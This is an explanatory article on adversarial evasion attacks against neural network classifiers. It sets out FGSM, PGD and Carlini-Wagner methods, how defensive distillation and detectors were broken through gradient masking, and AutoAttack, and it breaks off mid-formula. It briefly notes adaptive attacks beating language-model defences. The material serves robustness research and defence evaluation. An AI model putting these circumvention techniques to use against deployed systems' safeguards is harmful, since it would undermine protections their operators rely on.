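# Evasion attacks as a test of neural network robustness, and what it costs to craft them

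## What an evasion attack is and how it tests a network

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained machine-learning model to make the model give a wrong or forbidden output. The attacker does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. A typical one is a photograph whose pixels have all been changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that an image classifier puts it in the wrong class.

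*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) defines evasion, in contrast to data poisoning, as an attack in which the attacker may modify the inputs to a trained model but not its training data. A poisoning attacker adds doctored examples to the training data, which damages the model's weights before anyone uses it.

Criminals use evasion attacks to get spam or malware past a filter. Researchers use them to measure robustness, which is how often a model still answers correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail.

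### From spam filters to image classifiers

Early evasion attacks targeted spam filters. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described how spammers had learned to beat standard filters by adding words typical of legitimate mail and by breaking up suspicious words with stray punctuation. They modeled the contest as a game in which the filter adds up a score from a message's features and each change to a feature has a cost for the spammer. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score under the threshold. If that set costs more than a delivered message is worth, the spammer leaves the message unchanged.

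That method relied on the filter's simple additive score. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues presented a replacement, a search that works on any classifier whose score changes smoothly with the input, including neural networks. They tested it mainly on malware hidden in PDF files. The classifier counted keywords in the file's structure, and the attacker could only add keywords, since removing an object tends to corrupt the file. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear classifier.

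In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that the deep networks that had just become dominant in image recognition also had this problem. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, people could not tell the altered images from the originals. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with different architectures or training data.

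### The attacker's problem as a formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's task as a maximisation:

max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, δ the change the attacker adds, and L the loss that training reduces. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label, so it is about 0.1 when p is 90% and about 2.3 when p is 10%. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no input value may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. Image files commonly store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by up to eight steps.

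The attacker can also reverse the question by fixing the wrong answer and looking for the smallest change that produces it. Szegedy and colleagues worked this way, as Carlini and Wagner recount in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). This gives a distance for each image. Benchmarks now commonly use the fixed-budget form, which gives a yes or no that is easier to turn into a percentage.

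To solve the maximisation, an attacker needs a direction to search in, because there are too many candidate images to try them all. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three for each pixel. If each value has 17 permitted levels (eight up, eight down, or no change), the number of candidate images has about 3,780 digits.

### One step along the gradient

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives that direction. For each pixel value, it gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, the procedure used to compute gradients during training, computes all these rates in a single backward pass through the network.

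Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built the fastest attack from this. They keep only the sign of each entry and move every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method raised one ordinary neural network's error rate to 89.4% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, when it could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range.

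A linear classifier shows why such small changes have so large an effect. Suppose that a classifier multiplies each of 3,072 inputs by a weight, adds up the products and picks class A if the total is above zero. The weights have an average absolute size of 0.01 and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314. To push the total down, the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change moves the total by 0.0314 × 0.01 on average, about 0.0003, which is nothing. But all 3,072 changes push the same way:

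8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

The attack moves an image with a score of 0.5, well inside class A, to −0.46. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less because the effects of its changes mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same size and each change is equally likely to go up or down, the typical shift is about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller than the attack's. This is why a network can classify a noisy photograph correctly and still fail on an adversarial one that looks cleaner.

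Goodfellow and colleagues give ε · m · n as the general formula for how far the score can shift, where ε is the most each pixel may change, m is the average weight size and n is the number of input dimensions. Because ε stays fixed as n grows, an attacker can shift the score further on inputs with more dimensions. For a linear model, the gradient-sign step solves the attacker's problem exactly. Their classifier for telling a handwritten 3 from a 7 misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images altered by the step.

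They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because their parts behave in a largely linear way, but that claim has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks along the line from an image to its adversarial version. If the linear account were right, both images would lie in one region where the network is exactly linear. Instead, they lay in different regions, and the network was markedly less linear in the attack direction than in a random direction. So the sum above is exact for a linear classifier but only a guide to intuition for a deep network, because a deep network's gradient can change before the step is complete.

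### Many small steps

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD), and Mądry and colleagues made it the standard test. Despite the word "descent", the attacker is increasing the loss.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Run the network forwards to get the loss, then backwards to get the gradient.
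3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project: if a value has left the permitted band of ±ε around the original, set it back to the edge of the band. Do the same for values outside the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Seven such steps add up to 14/255, more than the budget, so the search can reach the edge of the band and still change course. They ran it against a network that had gone through adversarial training, which means that they had fed it adversarial examples, crafted afresh against its current weights, throughout its training. The results for a single set of weights were these:

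| Attack | Source of the gradients | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| One gradient-sign step | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on ordinary images only | 86.0% |

The network is the same in every row, but its score ranges from 86.0% down to 45.8% depending on the attacker. A robustness figure therefore means little without a description of the attack used to measure it.

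### Reasons for testing, and threat models

The right description depends on why someone runs the test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three common reasons.

The most obvious reason to test a network with evasion attacks is security. Someone profits when a malicious file passes as harmless or an advertisement gets past an ad-blocker, and the system's owner wants to know how hard that is. Some scenarios in the literature are less believable than others. Carlini and colleagues note that few real attackers have a financial motive to make a self-driving car misread a road sign.

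Another reason is to test worst-case reliability, which matters even when there is no attacker. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. An adversary who searches for it deliberately may find it, and if a strong adversary cannot, that is good evidence that it won't happen by chance either.

The remaining reason is to compare classifiers with human perception. Image classifiers match or exceed people on some tasks, yet an adversary can often reduce their accuracy to that of random guessing with changes that would not fool a person. This suggests that machines and people reach their decisions in different ways. The difference may not be absolute, since some adversarial examples also appear to fool people who see an image only briefly.

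Every evasion test needs a written threat model that states the attacker's goal, what the attacker may change, and by how much. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). A limit on pixel changes suits images, but a malware author cares only that the program still does its harm. Carlini and colleagues concede that small pixel limits match real threats poorly, but they defend them as a minimum test, arguing that a model that fails under such a small limit will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.

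The threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, which may include probabilities or just the final label, and often has a limited number of queries. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume white-box access by default, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. A defense may still rely on a small, replaceable secret, like a cryptographic key, but not on a secret algorithm.

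A transfer attack falls between the two. The attacker trains a substitute model, crafts adversarial examples on it with full access, and uses them on the target. The last two rows of the table are transfer attacks, and their effect depended heavily on how the substitute was trained. Examples from a copy with the same adversarial training lowered the target's accuracy by 23 points, while examples from an ordinarily trained copy lowered it by barely more than one. A rough substitute can be enough against less protected targets. In the PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on 100 files with labels obtained from the target, and the attack worked only slightly less often than with full knowledge.

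### Why the test is one-sided

The two usual measures are robust accuracy and attack success rate. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a specified attack within a specified budget. Attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack achieves its aim. The two generally don't add up to 100%, because attackers normally skip inputs that the model already gets wrong. In the table above, the 20-step attack lowered accuracy from 87.3% to 45.8%, so it succeeded on about 48% of the images that the model had originally classified correctly (41.5 / 87.3).

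Now take a single image. If the attack finds a harmful change within the budget, such a change exists, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. If the attack finds nothing, there are two possibilities: no harmful change exists, or one exists and the search missed it. The attack cannot tell them apart. Over a whole test set, every success is a real weakness and some of the failures may be weaknesses too, so

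true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy.

Testing a network with an attack gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 network, the gradient-sign step alone would have given 56.1%, but the later rows show that the true value is at most 45.8%. Only a mathematical proof, such as randomised smoothing provides for certain classifiers, can establish a lower bound.

A network's measured robustness can be well above its true robustness. In the PDF experiments, neural networks at first looked much more robust than the other classifiers. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the network's score, where the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps because it had no direction to follow. When they added a term that pulled each malicious file towards the features of legitimate ones, the search continued and evasion became much easier.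 This was an early case of what researchers now call gradient masking, where gradients become useless to the attacker but adversarial examples still exist.

Seven years later the same kind of error was widespread. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested more than 50 published models with stronger attacks. For 13 of them, robust accuracy fell by more than 10% from the published figure. This was partly because ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, which lets the loss level off early, well short of what a better search reaches. A tester who doubles the number of steps and sees no change may conclude that the attack has found every adversarial example, when it has actually got stuck.

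There is a serious argument that PGD still comes close to the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points, but the loss at those points was nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they noted that isolated higher peaks could exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for networks trained as theirs were, and Croce and Hein still counted adversarial training among the few defences that nobody had defeated by 2020. It does not apply to a new defence that distorts the gradients, where a tester most needs the reassurance.

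How much a failed attack counts as evidence of robustness depends on how hard the attacker tried and whether the attack was working properly. Carlini and colleagues ask for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the particular defence, and they see very little value in results from off-the-shelf attacks. They also list checks that expose a broken attack. Iterative attacks should beat single-step ones, and white-box attacks should beat black-box ones because the white-box attacker knows more. A larger budget must raise the success rate, and with a large enough budget accuracy must fall to the level of guessing. Mądry and colleagues used this last check against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 of the brightness range. An attacker who may move each pixel by more than half the range can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier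 could label with 70% accuracy.

### What an attack costs

If the result depends on effort, the effort needs a unit. For an automated attack on one input, the attack cost is

steps × model evaluations per step × computation per evaluation,

and on top of that comes the human time spent designing the attack. (The price that Dalvi and colleagues gave to each altered word is something else. It is the damage that a change does to the attacker's own message, and in image tests the budget ε takes its place.)

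A PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, as Croce and Hein note, which is little computation for an attack. Restarts multiply the number of steps. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% robust accuracy for their adversarially trained network with 40 steps from one starting point, and 89.3% with 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. The stronger attack used up to 2,000 steps per image, 50 times as many, and lowered the measured accuracy by about four points.

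The main factor in the effort of crafting an attack depends on the attacker's access to the network. A black-box attacker cannot run the backward pass, so they have to work out which direction to change the input from many queries, and they need even more if the target returns only a label. A transfer attacker queries the target only to label data for the substitute model, if at all, and does the rest of the work on their own machine.

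Larger networks generally need more floating-point operations (FLOPs) for each evaluation, or pass. If one network takes ten times as many FLOPs per pass as another, and an attack succeeds against both after the same number of steps, the attack on the first takes ten times as much computation, although that network is no harder to fool. The defender gains little from this increase, because every ordinary use of the larger network also takes more computation. An increase in the number of steps, however, would mean that adversarial examples had become harder to find, and only the attacker would need more computation.

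Papers record human time less than any other resource an attack requires. Carlini and colleagues mention that researchers who re-examined a set of defences presented at a 2018 machine-learning conference spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as evaluating them. Once someone has designed a working attack and released the code, though, the next attacker needs only the computation to run it.

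## Defensive distillation: a defence that only looked robust

Defensive distillation, a training method introduced in November 2015, blocked a leading attack on image classifiers almost completely but did not remove the adversarial examples. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that it cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on a handwritten-digit network and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Eight months later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, made small changes to the same attack and succeeded on 96.4% of images against their own copy of the defended digit network.

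### Training at a high temperature

The last layer of a classifier turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function. Defensive distillation uses a version with an extra constant T, the temperature:

Fᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σₗ exp(zₗ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and Fᵢ is its probability. Ordinary networks use T = 1, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. On CIFAR-10, the highest probability averaged 0.72 at T = 1 and 0.11 at T = 40, just above the 0.10 of an even split across ten classes.

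Hinton and colleagues had introduced distillation to compress a large network into a small one. The defensive variant keeps the network the same size and works like this:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with T set high (the paper tried values up to 100).
2. Run it on the training images and keep its probabilities as new, "soft" labels. A badly written 7 might get 60% for seven and 40% for one.
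3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set T back to 1 and put the second network to use.

Papernot and colleagues reasoned that ordinary labels push a network towards total confidence, even on ambiguous images, while soft labels teach it which classes resemble each other. They expected a smoother function, whose output would change less when an attacker nudged a pixel. They also derived how strongly each probability responds to a pixel xⱼ:

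∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (Fᵢ / T) · Σₗ Fₗ (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

For fixed logits, a higher softmax temperature T makes the network's output less sensitive to changes in its input. Papernot et al. believed that the weights would keep this low sensitivity after T went back to 1, though they said that this step needed more formal analysis.

The method was attractive because it needed no new architecture and did not slow the network down in use. At T = 20, accuracy on clean images fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10.

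The attack in their test was the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which some of the same researchers had designed. It is used to make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class. Each step uses the network's derivatives to find the pixels that will help most and sets them to an extreme value. An attempt ends and counts as a failure if it has changed more than 112 input values, about 14% of an MNIST image. The researchers took 100 images from each dataset and tried all nine wrong classes for each, so the 0.45% is about four successes in 900 attempts.

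"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" reported that distillation raised the average share of an MNIST image an attacker had to change from 1.55% to 14.08%. The second figure is almost exactly the limit at which the attack stopped, so it probably reflects that limit more than the network's robustness.

### Why the gradients vanished

The derivation assumes fixed logits, but training changes them. A network trained at T = 100 still has to match its labels, so it learns logits about 100 times larger, which cancels the division by T. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's logits summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. When T returns to 1, the logits stay large but are no longer divided by 100.

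Suppose an ordinary network gives the correct digit a logit of 5 and each of the other nine a logit of 0. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 94.3% for the correct digit and 0.6% for each wrong one. For the usual loss, −log p, where p is the correct digit's probability, the gradient with respect to a wrong class's logit equals that class's probability, here about 0.006, which is small but still usable by an attacker.

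During training at T = 100, logits of 500 and 0 produce the same probabilities as logits of 5 and 0 would at T = 1. When the trained network is run at T = 1, logits of 500 and 0 give each wrong class a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number that the common 32-bit format can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a zero. This makes the computed loss gradient zero, even though the logits respond to each pixel about 100 times more strongly than in a network trained at T = 1. The gradient-sign step therefore returns the original image.

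The table shows this example alongside the attack success rates that Papernot and colleagues measured. The second column contains values calculated for the made-up network above.

| Training temperature | Probability of each wrong class at T = 1 (example) | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 10⁻³ | 91% | 92.78% |
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 82.23% | 87.67% |
| 5 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 24.67% | 67% |
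| 10 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 0.45% | 5.11% |

On MNIST the attack has nearly stopped working by T = 20, the same temperature at which the example reaches the limit of 32-bit numbers. Real logits vary from image to image, so this match is only limited evidence for the explanation. The attack's success rate falls more slowly on CIFAR-10, which fits the same explanation because that network was less confident to begin with and its logits were probably closer together. Papernot and colleagues attributed the levelling-off to the soft labels, which are already close to uniform at these temperatures and can't get much smoother.

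The measurements in "Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" gave reason to doubt the defence. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 8 had an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ without distillation, compared with 7,908 with distillation at T = 100. The paper took this as evidence that the network had become smoother, but it had computed the gradients in 32-bit precision, which starts to lose accuracy below about 10⁻³⁸, so most of these values were effectively zero.

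A vanished gradient doesn't make a network robust. If all the logits of an ordinary network are multiplied by 100, the largest logit is still the largest, so the network gives the same answer as before on every possible image, and every adversarial example still works. But the gradient of the probabilities vanishes, so an attack that relies on it has no direction to follow. This is pure gradient masking, and a distilled network comes close to it.

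### The first break

Papernot and colleagues had considered whether an attacker might adapt to defensive distillation. They argued that existing attacks were already approximately optimal whatever the target, and that it was unclear how knowing about the defence would help, but acknowledged that other existing attacks might do better. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) then reported that the defence also resisted the fast gradient sign method.

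An attacker who knows that training inflated the logits by a factor of T can divide them by T before computing the softmax, which restores the gradients. Carlini and Wagner did this, and also simplified the rule for choosing pixels so that the attack changed one at a time instead of searching over pairs. The modified attack reached the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of images by changing 36.4 pixels on average. At one gradient computation per pixel, that is a few dozen passes through a small network. The same attack on an undefended network succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. They warned that this comparison is not quite fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

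The original JSMA could also work directly on the logits, which avoids the vanishing softmax gradient, but this version failed on distilled networks for a different reason. It weights all logit changes equally, so a rise from −100 to −90, which leaves a class with practically no probability, counts as much as a fall from 10 to 0 in the leading class, which changes the answer. The attack would skip a useful pixel because of logit changes in classes that had no chance of winning, and larger logits made this worse. Neither version's failure had to do with whether adversarial examples existed.

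### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The same two researchers then built a stronger attack that did not depend on the details of distillation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* sets out the attacker's problem as a minimisation:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The first term keeps the change δ small. The second is a penalty that reaches zero once the network gives the wrong class t that the attacker wants. The constant c sets the balance between them, and the attack searches for the smallest c that still produces an adversarial example. The penalty is

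f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Z_t(x′), −κ )

where Z stands for the logits. It measures how far the target class trails the strongest other class. With κ = 0 the attack is content once the target draws level, and a larger κ makes it continue until the target leads by a margin of κ.

This penalty is computed from the logits, before the softmax. If the true class has a logit of 500 and the target has 0, the penalty is 500, and raising the target's logit by one reduces the penalty by one. The slope is the same in an ordinary network with logits of 5 and 0. Inflated logits change only the penalty's scale, and the search for c compensates for that.

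Carlini and Wagner chose this function after comparing seven candidates, one of which applied the same formula to probabilities instead of logits. On an undefended digit network, with randomly chosen targets, the probability version found an adversarial example for 44% of images and the logit version for 100%. The probability version did worse because probabilities barely change near the original image but change sharply near the boundary between classes. For one of the probability-based functions, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example. A constant c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on.

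The attack must also keep pixel values between 0 and 1. It does this by setting x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over the new variable w. It then rounds each pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels that an image file can store, and counts a success only if the rounded image still produces the intended misclassification.

There are three versions, one for each common way of measuring the size of a change:

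- **L2** is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images. Gradient descent handles it directly, so the other two versions build on the same machinery.
- **L0** is the number of changed pixels. The attack runs the L2 version, finds the pixel that contributes least to the result, restores it and forbids any further change to it. It repeats this until it can no longer find an adversarial example.
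- **L∞** is the largest change to any single pixel value, the measure behind the budget ε. Penalising only the largest change makes the search swing back and forth between pixels, so the attack penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% each round.

All three versions succeeded on every image, on ordinary and on distilled networks. That figure alone says less than it seems to, because the attack counted a success no matter how much it had to change. The distances tell more. These are averages for randomly chosen targets, with brightness running from 0 to 1 and the distilled networks trained at T = 100:

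| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes the benefit of distillation as almost nil, which is fair for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, distillation made a real difference, increasing the L2 and L∞ changes an attack needed by about 80%, but those changes were very small to begin with. Even with distillation, the L∞ change needed was 0.023, or about six brightness steps out of 255, which is within the usual budget of eight.

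The stronger search required more computation. In the comparison of penalty functions, the attack tried 20 values of c and took 10,000 gradient steps for each, or 200,000 steps per image, though 1,000 steps per value usually gave nearly the same result. The L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. Even so, no attack took longer than a few minutes on any image, which is a short time for an attacker who needs one particular image to work.

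The attack also succeeded every time against Inception v3, a much larger network for ImageNet photographs. With random targets, the average L∞ change was 0.006, less than half that for the undefended CIFAR-10 network. Both the network and the images were larger than in the CIFAR-10 test, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The older JSMA could not run on ImageNet because its search over pairs of pixel values would have needed about 2³⁶ operations at every step. A tester who relied on JSMA would have recorded no successful attacks, even though the network was vulnerable.

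### Evidence of masking

Two further experiments show that distillation made adversarial examples harder for JSMA to find but did not remove them. Carlini and Wagner trained digit networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. Their reimplementation of JSMA succeeded less often as the temperature rose, as in the original paper. With their new L2 attack, however, temperature had no visible effect on the distance to the nearest adversarial example found (a correlation of −0.05).

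In the other experiment, they crafted adversarial examples on an ordinary network, without using the distilled network's gradients, and then tested them on a distilled network. They raised κ so that the ordinary network was very confident in the wrong answer. At κ = 40, practically all of the examples also fooled the distilled network. Between two ordinary networks κ = 20 had been enough, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder but did not prevent it.

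Dividing the logits by T made other attacks work again, but the fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* does not explain why. Other later evidence also indicates that the defence is weak. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that simpler attacks from before 2016 can also get past it. *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found only a slight gain in robustness on text classifiers, using an attack that did not rely on the exact size of the gradient. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), which proposes a revised version, acknowledges that attackers can evade the original and identifies gradient masking as a cause.

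### The same error in later defences

After several failures of this kind, many researchers stopped trying to classify adversarial examples correctly and tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers, attacking each with increasing knowledge of the defence. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was there. All ten failed against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets such as MNIST.

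Two of the detectors learned from examples of adversarial images. One added an eleventh class for them to the digit classifier, and the other trained a separate network. On MNIST, the first caught 98.5% and the second 98% of adversarial examples made without regard to the detector. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the first one directly, treating "adversarial" as one more class to avoid, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 change rose from 2.05 to 2.26.

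The separate detector took more thought to attack, because the attack had to fool two networks at once. They merged the two networks into a single function with eleven scores, in which the "adversarial" score was highest exactly when the detector raised an alarm. Their usual attack on this function also succeeded every time, with an average change of 2.31. They had designed the merged score to vary smoothly, because a more obvious choice often made a detector look far stronger than it was. The common mistake in these ten evaluations was to test a detector only on attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

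Gradient masking came back on a larger scale the next year. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018, that claimed white-box robustness. Seven of them relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those completely and one in part. The researchers sorted the causes into three kinds, each with its own remedy:

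- Some defences put a step in front of the network that has no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values. The attacker runs the real step on the way forward and substitutes a smooth approximation on the way back.
- Others transform the image at random, so that each gradient reflects only one draw. The attacker averages over many draws. If this takes 30 draws, every attack step costs 30 times as much, so randomness does raise the attack cost, but only by a fixed factor.
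- Others run a long chain of computations in which the gradient shrinks or blows up, as it did with distillation. The attacker rewrites the problem to bypass the chain.

Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not depend on masking.

By 2020 most authors knew they were supposed to attack their own defences, but the results were still poor. Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry circumvented all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, most of which the designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. Masked gradients were now only part of the problem. Some designers had attacked only one component of their defence. Others had combined several loss terms into a complicated objective that was hard to optimise, or had copied a technique from the 2018 study that did not suit their defence. The successful attacks were often simpler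 than the designers' own.

Gradient masking was still making defences look robust in 2024. *Ensemble everything everywhere*, by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, shows a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines the predictions of several of its layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Attacks on the defence also produced changes that looked to a person like the target class, which seemed to support the claim of robustness. Jie Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, traced much of the apparent robustness to the randomness and the way the defence combined its predictions, both of which masked the gradients. Using standard adaptive techniques, they brought the accuracy below 20%.

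The pattern extends beyond images. In 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve defences for language models. Most had been published with attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

These counts show that a designer's own test, even a sincere one, is weak evidence of robustness. They do not measure how often defences fail in general, because the auditors picked defences whose designers had made strong claims, and many of the same people carried out the audits.

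### Checks for a broken attack

The audits produced the following checks, which a tester can run before believing a good result. Each detects a particular kind of failure, and several also appear in Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide.

1. **Remove the budget.** Success must then reach 100%, since the attacker can simply swap in a picture of something else. Earlier attacks failed this check on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner set no limit on the change, and those attacks still found nothing.
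2. **Look at the gradients.** If most are zero or at the edge of numerical precision, the attack has nothing to follow. The 7,908 CIFAR-10 images would have raised the alarm.
3. **Try methods that use no gradients.** If random noise within the budget finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, the gradient attack is broken.
4. **Transfer confident examples from an undefended network.** If these work better than a white-box attack on the defended network, its gradients are misleading.
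5. **Attack the whole system.** The loss should cover every part of the defence, including detectors and random steps, and it should fall when the attack gets closer to its aim.
6. **Find out why an attack fails.** Carlini and Wagner asked designers for an argument that existing attacks cannot be adapted. For distillation no such argument existed, since dividing by T was enough.

A defence that fails one of these checks has not been properly tested. Passing them all is less conclusive, because it shows only that the attack is not broken in a familiar way.

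### The objection that adaptive attacks are bespoke

Many researchers find adaptive attacks unsatisfactory as a test because they take a lot of an expert's time and the result depends on who did the work. If one defence keeps 50% accuracy under its designers' attack and another keeps 45% under a different attack, nobody can tell which is more robust, because the first team may have put less effort into its attack.

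The objection is right about ranking defences, which requires the same attack on every entry. AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning, meets that requirement. But a fixed attack can't replace an adaptive one. According to *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, defensive distillation defeated every attack method known when it appeared. Once a test is fixed, designers can also unintentionally build a defence that disables it.

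The objection has much less force against a successful attack, because anyone can confirm the success, however unusual the method. Testers can also combine the upper bounds on robust accuracy from different attackers. A single success by any attack within the budget shows that the model is not robust on that image, so the best estimate of robust accuracy is the share of images on which every attack failed.

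Crafting attacks still takes human time, and very few people do the work. Some of it only has to be done once. The logit penalty from 2016 was still the basis of the attacks on the ten detectors a year later, and averaging over random draws became a routine tool. But someone has to read each new defence closely enough to see what it does to the gradients, and researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can do this.

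## RobustBench: a standard attack on small-image classifiers

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so every entry faces the same attacks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues argued in *RobustBench* (2020) that without such a standard, nobody could tell which of several thousand papers had improved robustness and which had only made the usual attacks fail. The largest ranking uses CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

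### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack from two new versions of PGD and two existing attacks. They run in sequence, each one only on the images that survived the attacks before it:

1. **Auto-PGD with the usual loss** takes 100 steps towards any wrong answer.
2. **Auto-PGD with a targeted loss** takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes in turn.
3. **FAB** looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the boundary into a given wrong class, again with 100 steps for each of nine classes.
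4. **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It makes random changes, keeps those that bring the network closer to an error, and stops after 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly before any attack and all four attacks fail on it. Testing such an image takes 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack needs no tuning because it sets its own step size and uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the network's outputs. Its Auto-PGD search starts with steps of twice the budget, long enough to cross the whole permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. It does the same if the best loss hasn't improved over an interval in which the step size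 stayed the same. The search therefore begins by exploring widely and ends with small corrections, and the tester chooses only the number of steps.

The second change addresses the problem that made defensive distillation look robust. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio is

DLR = −(z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

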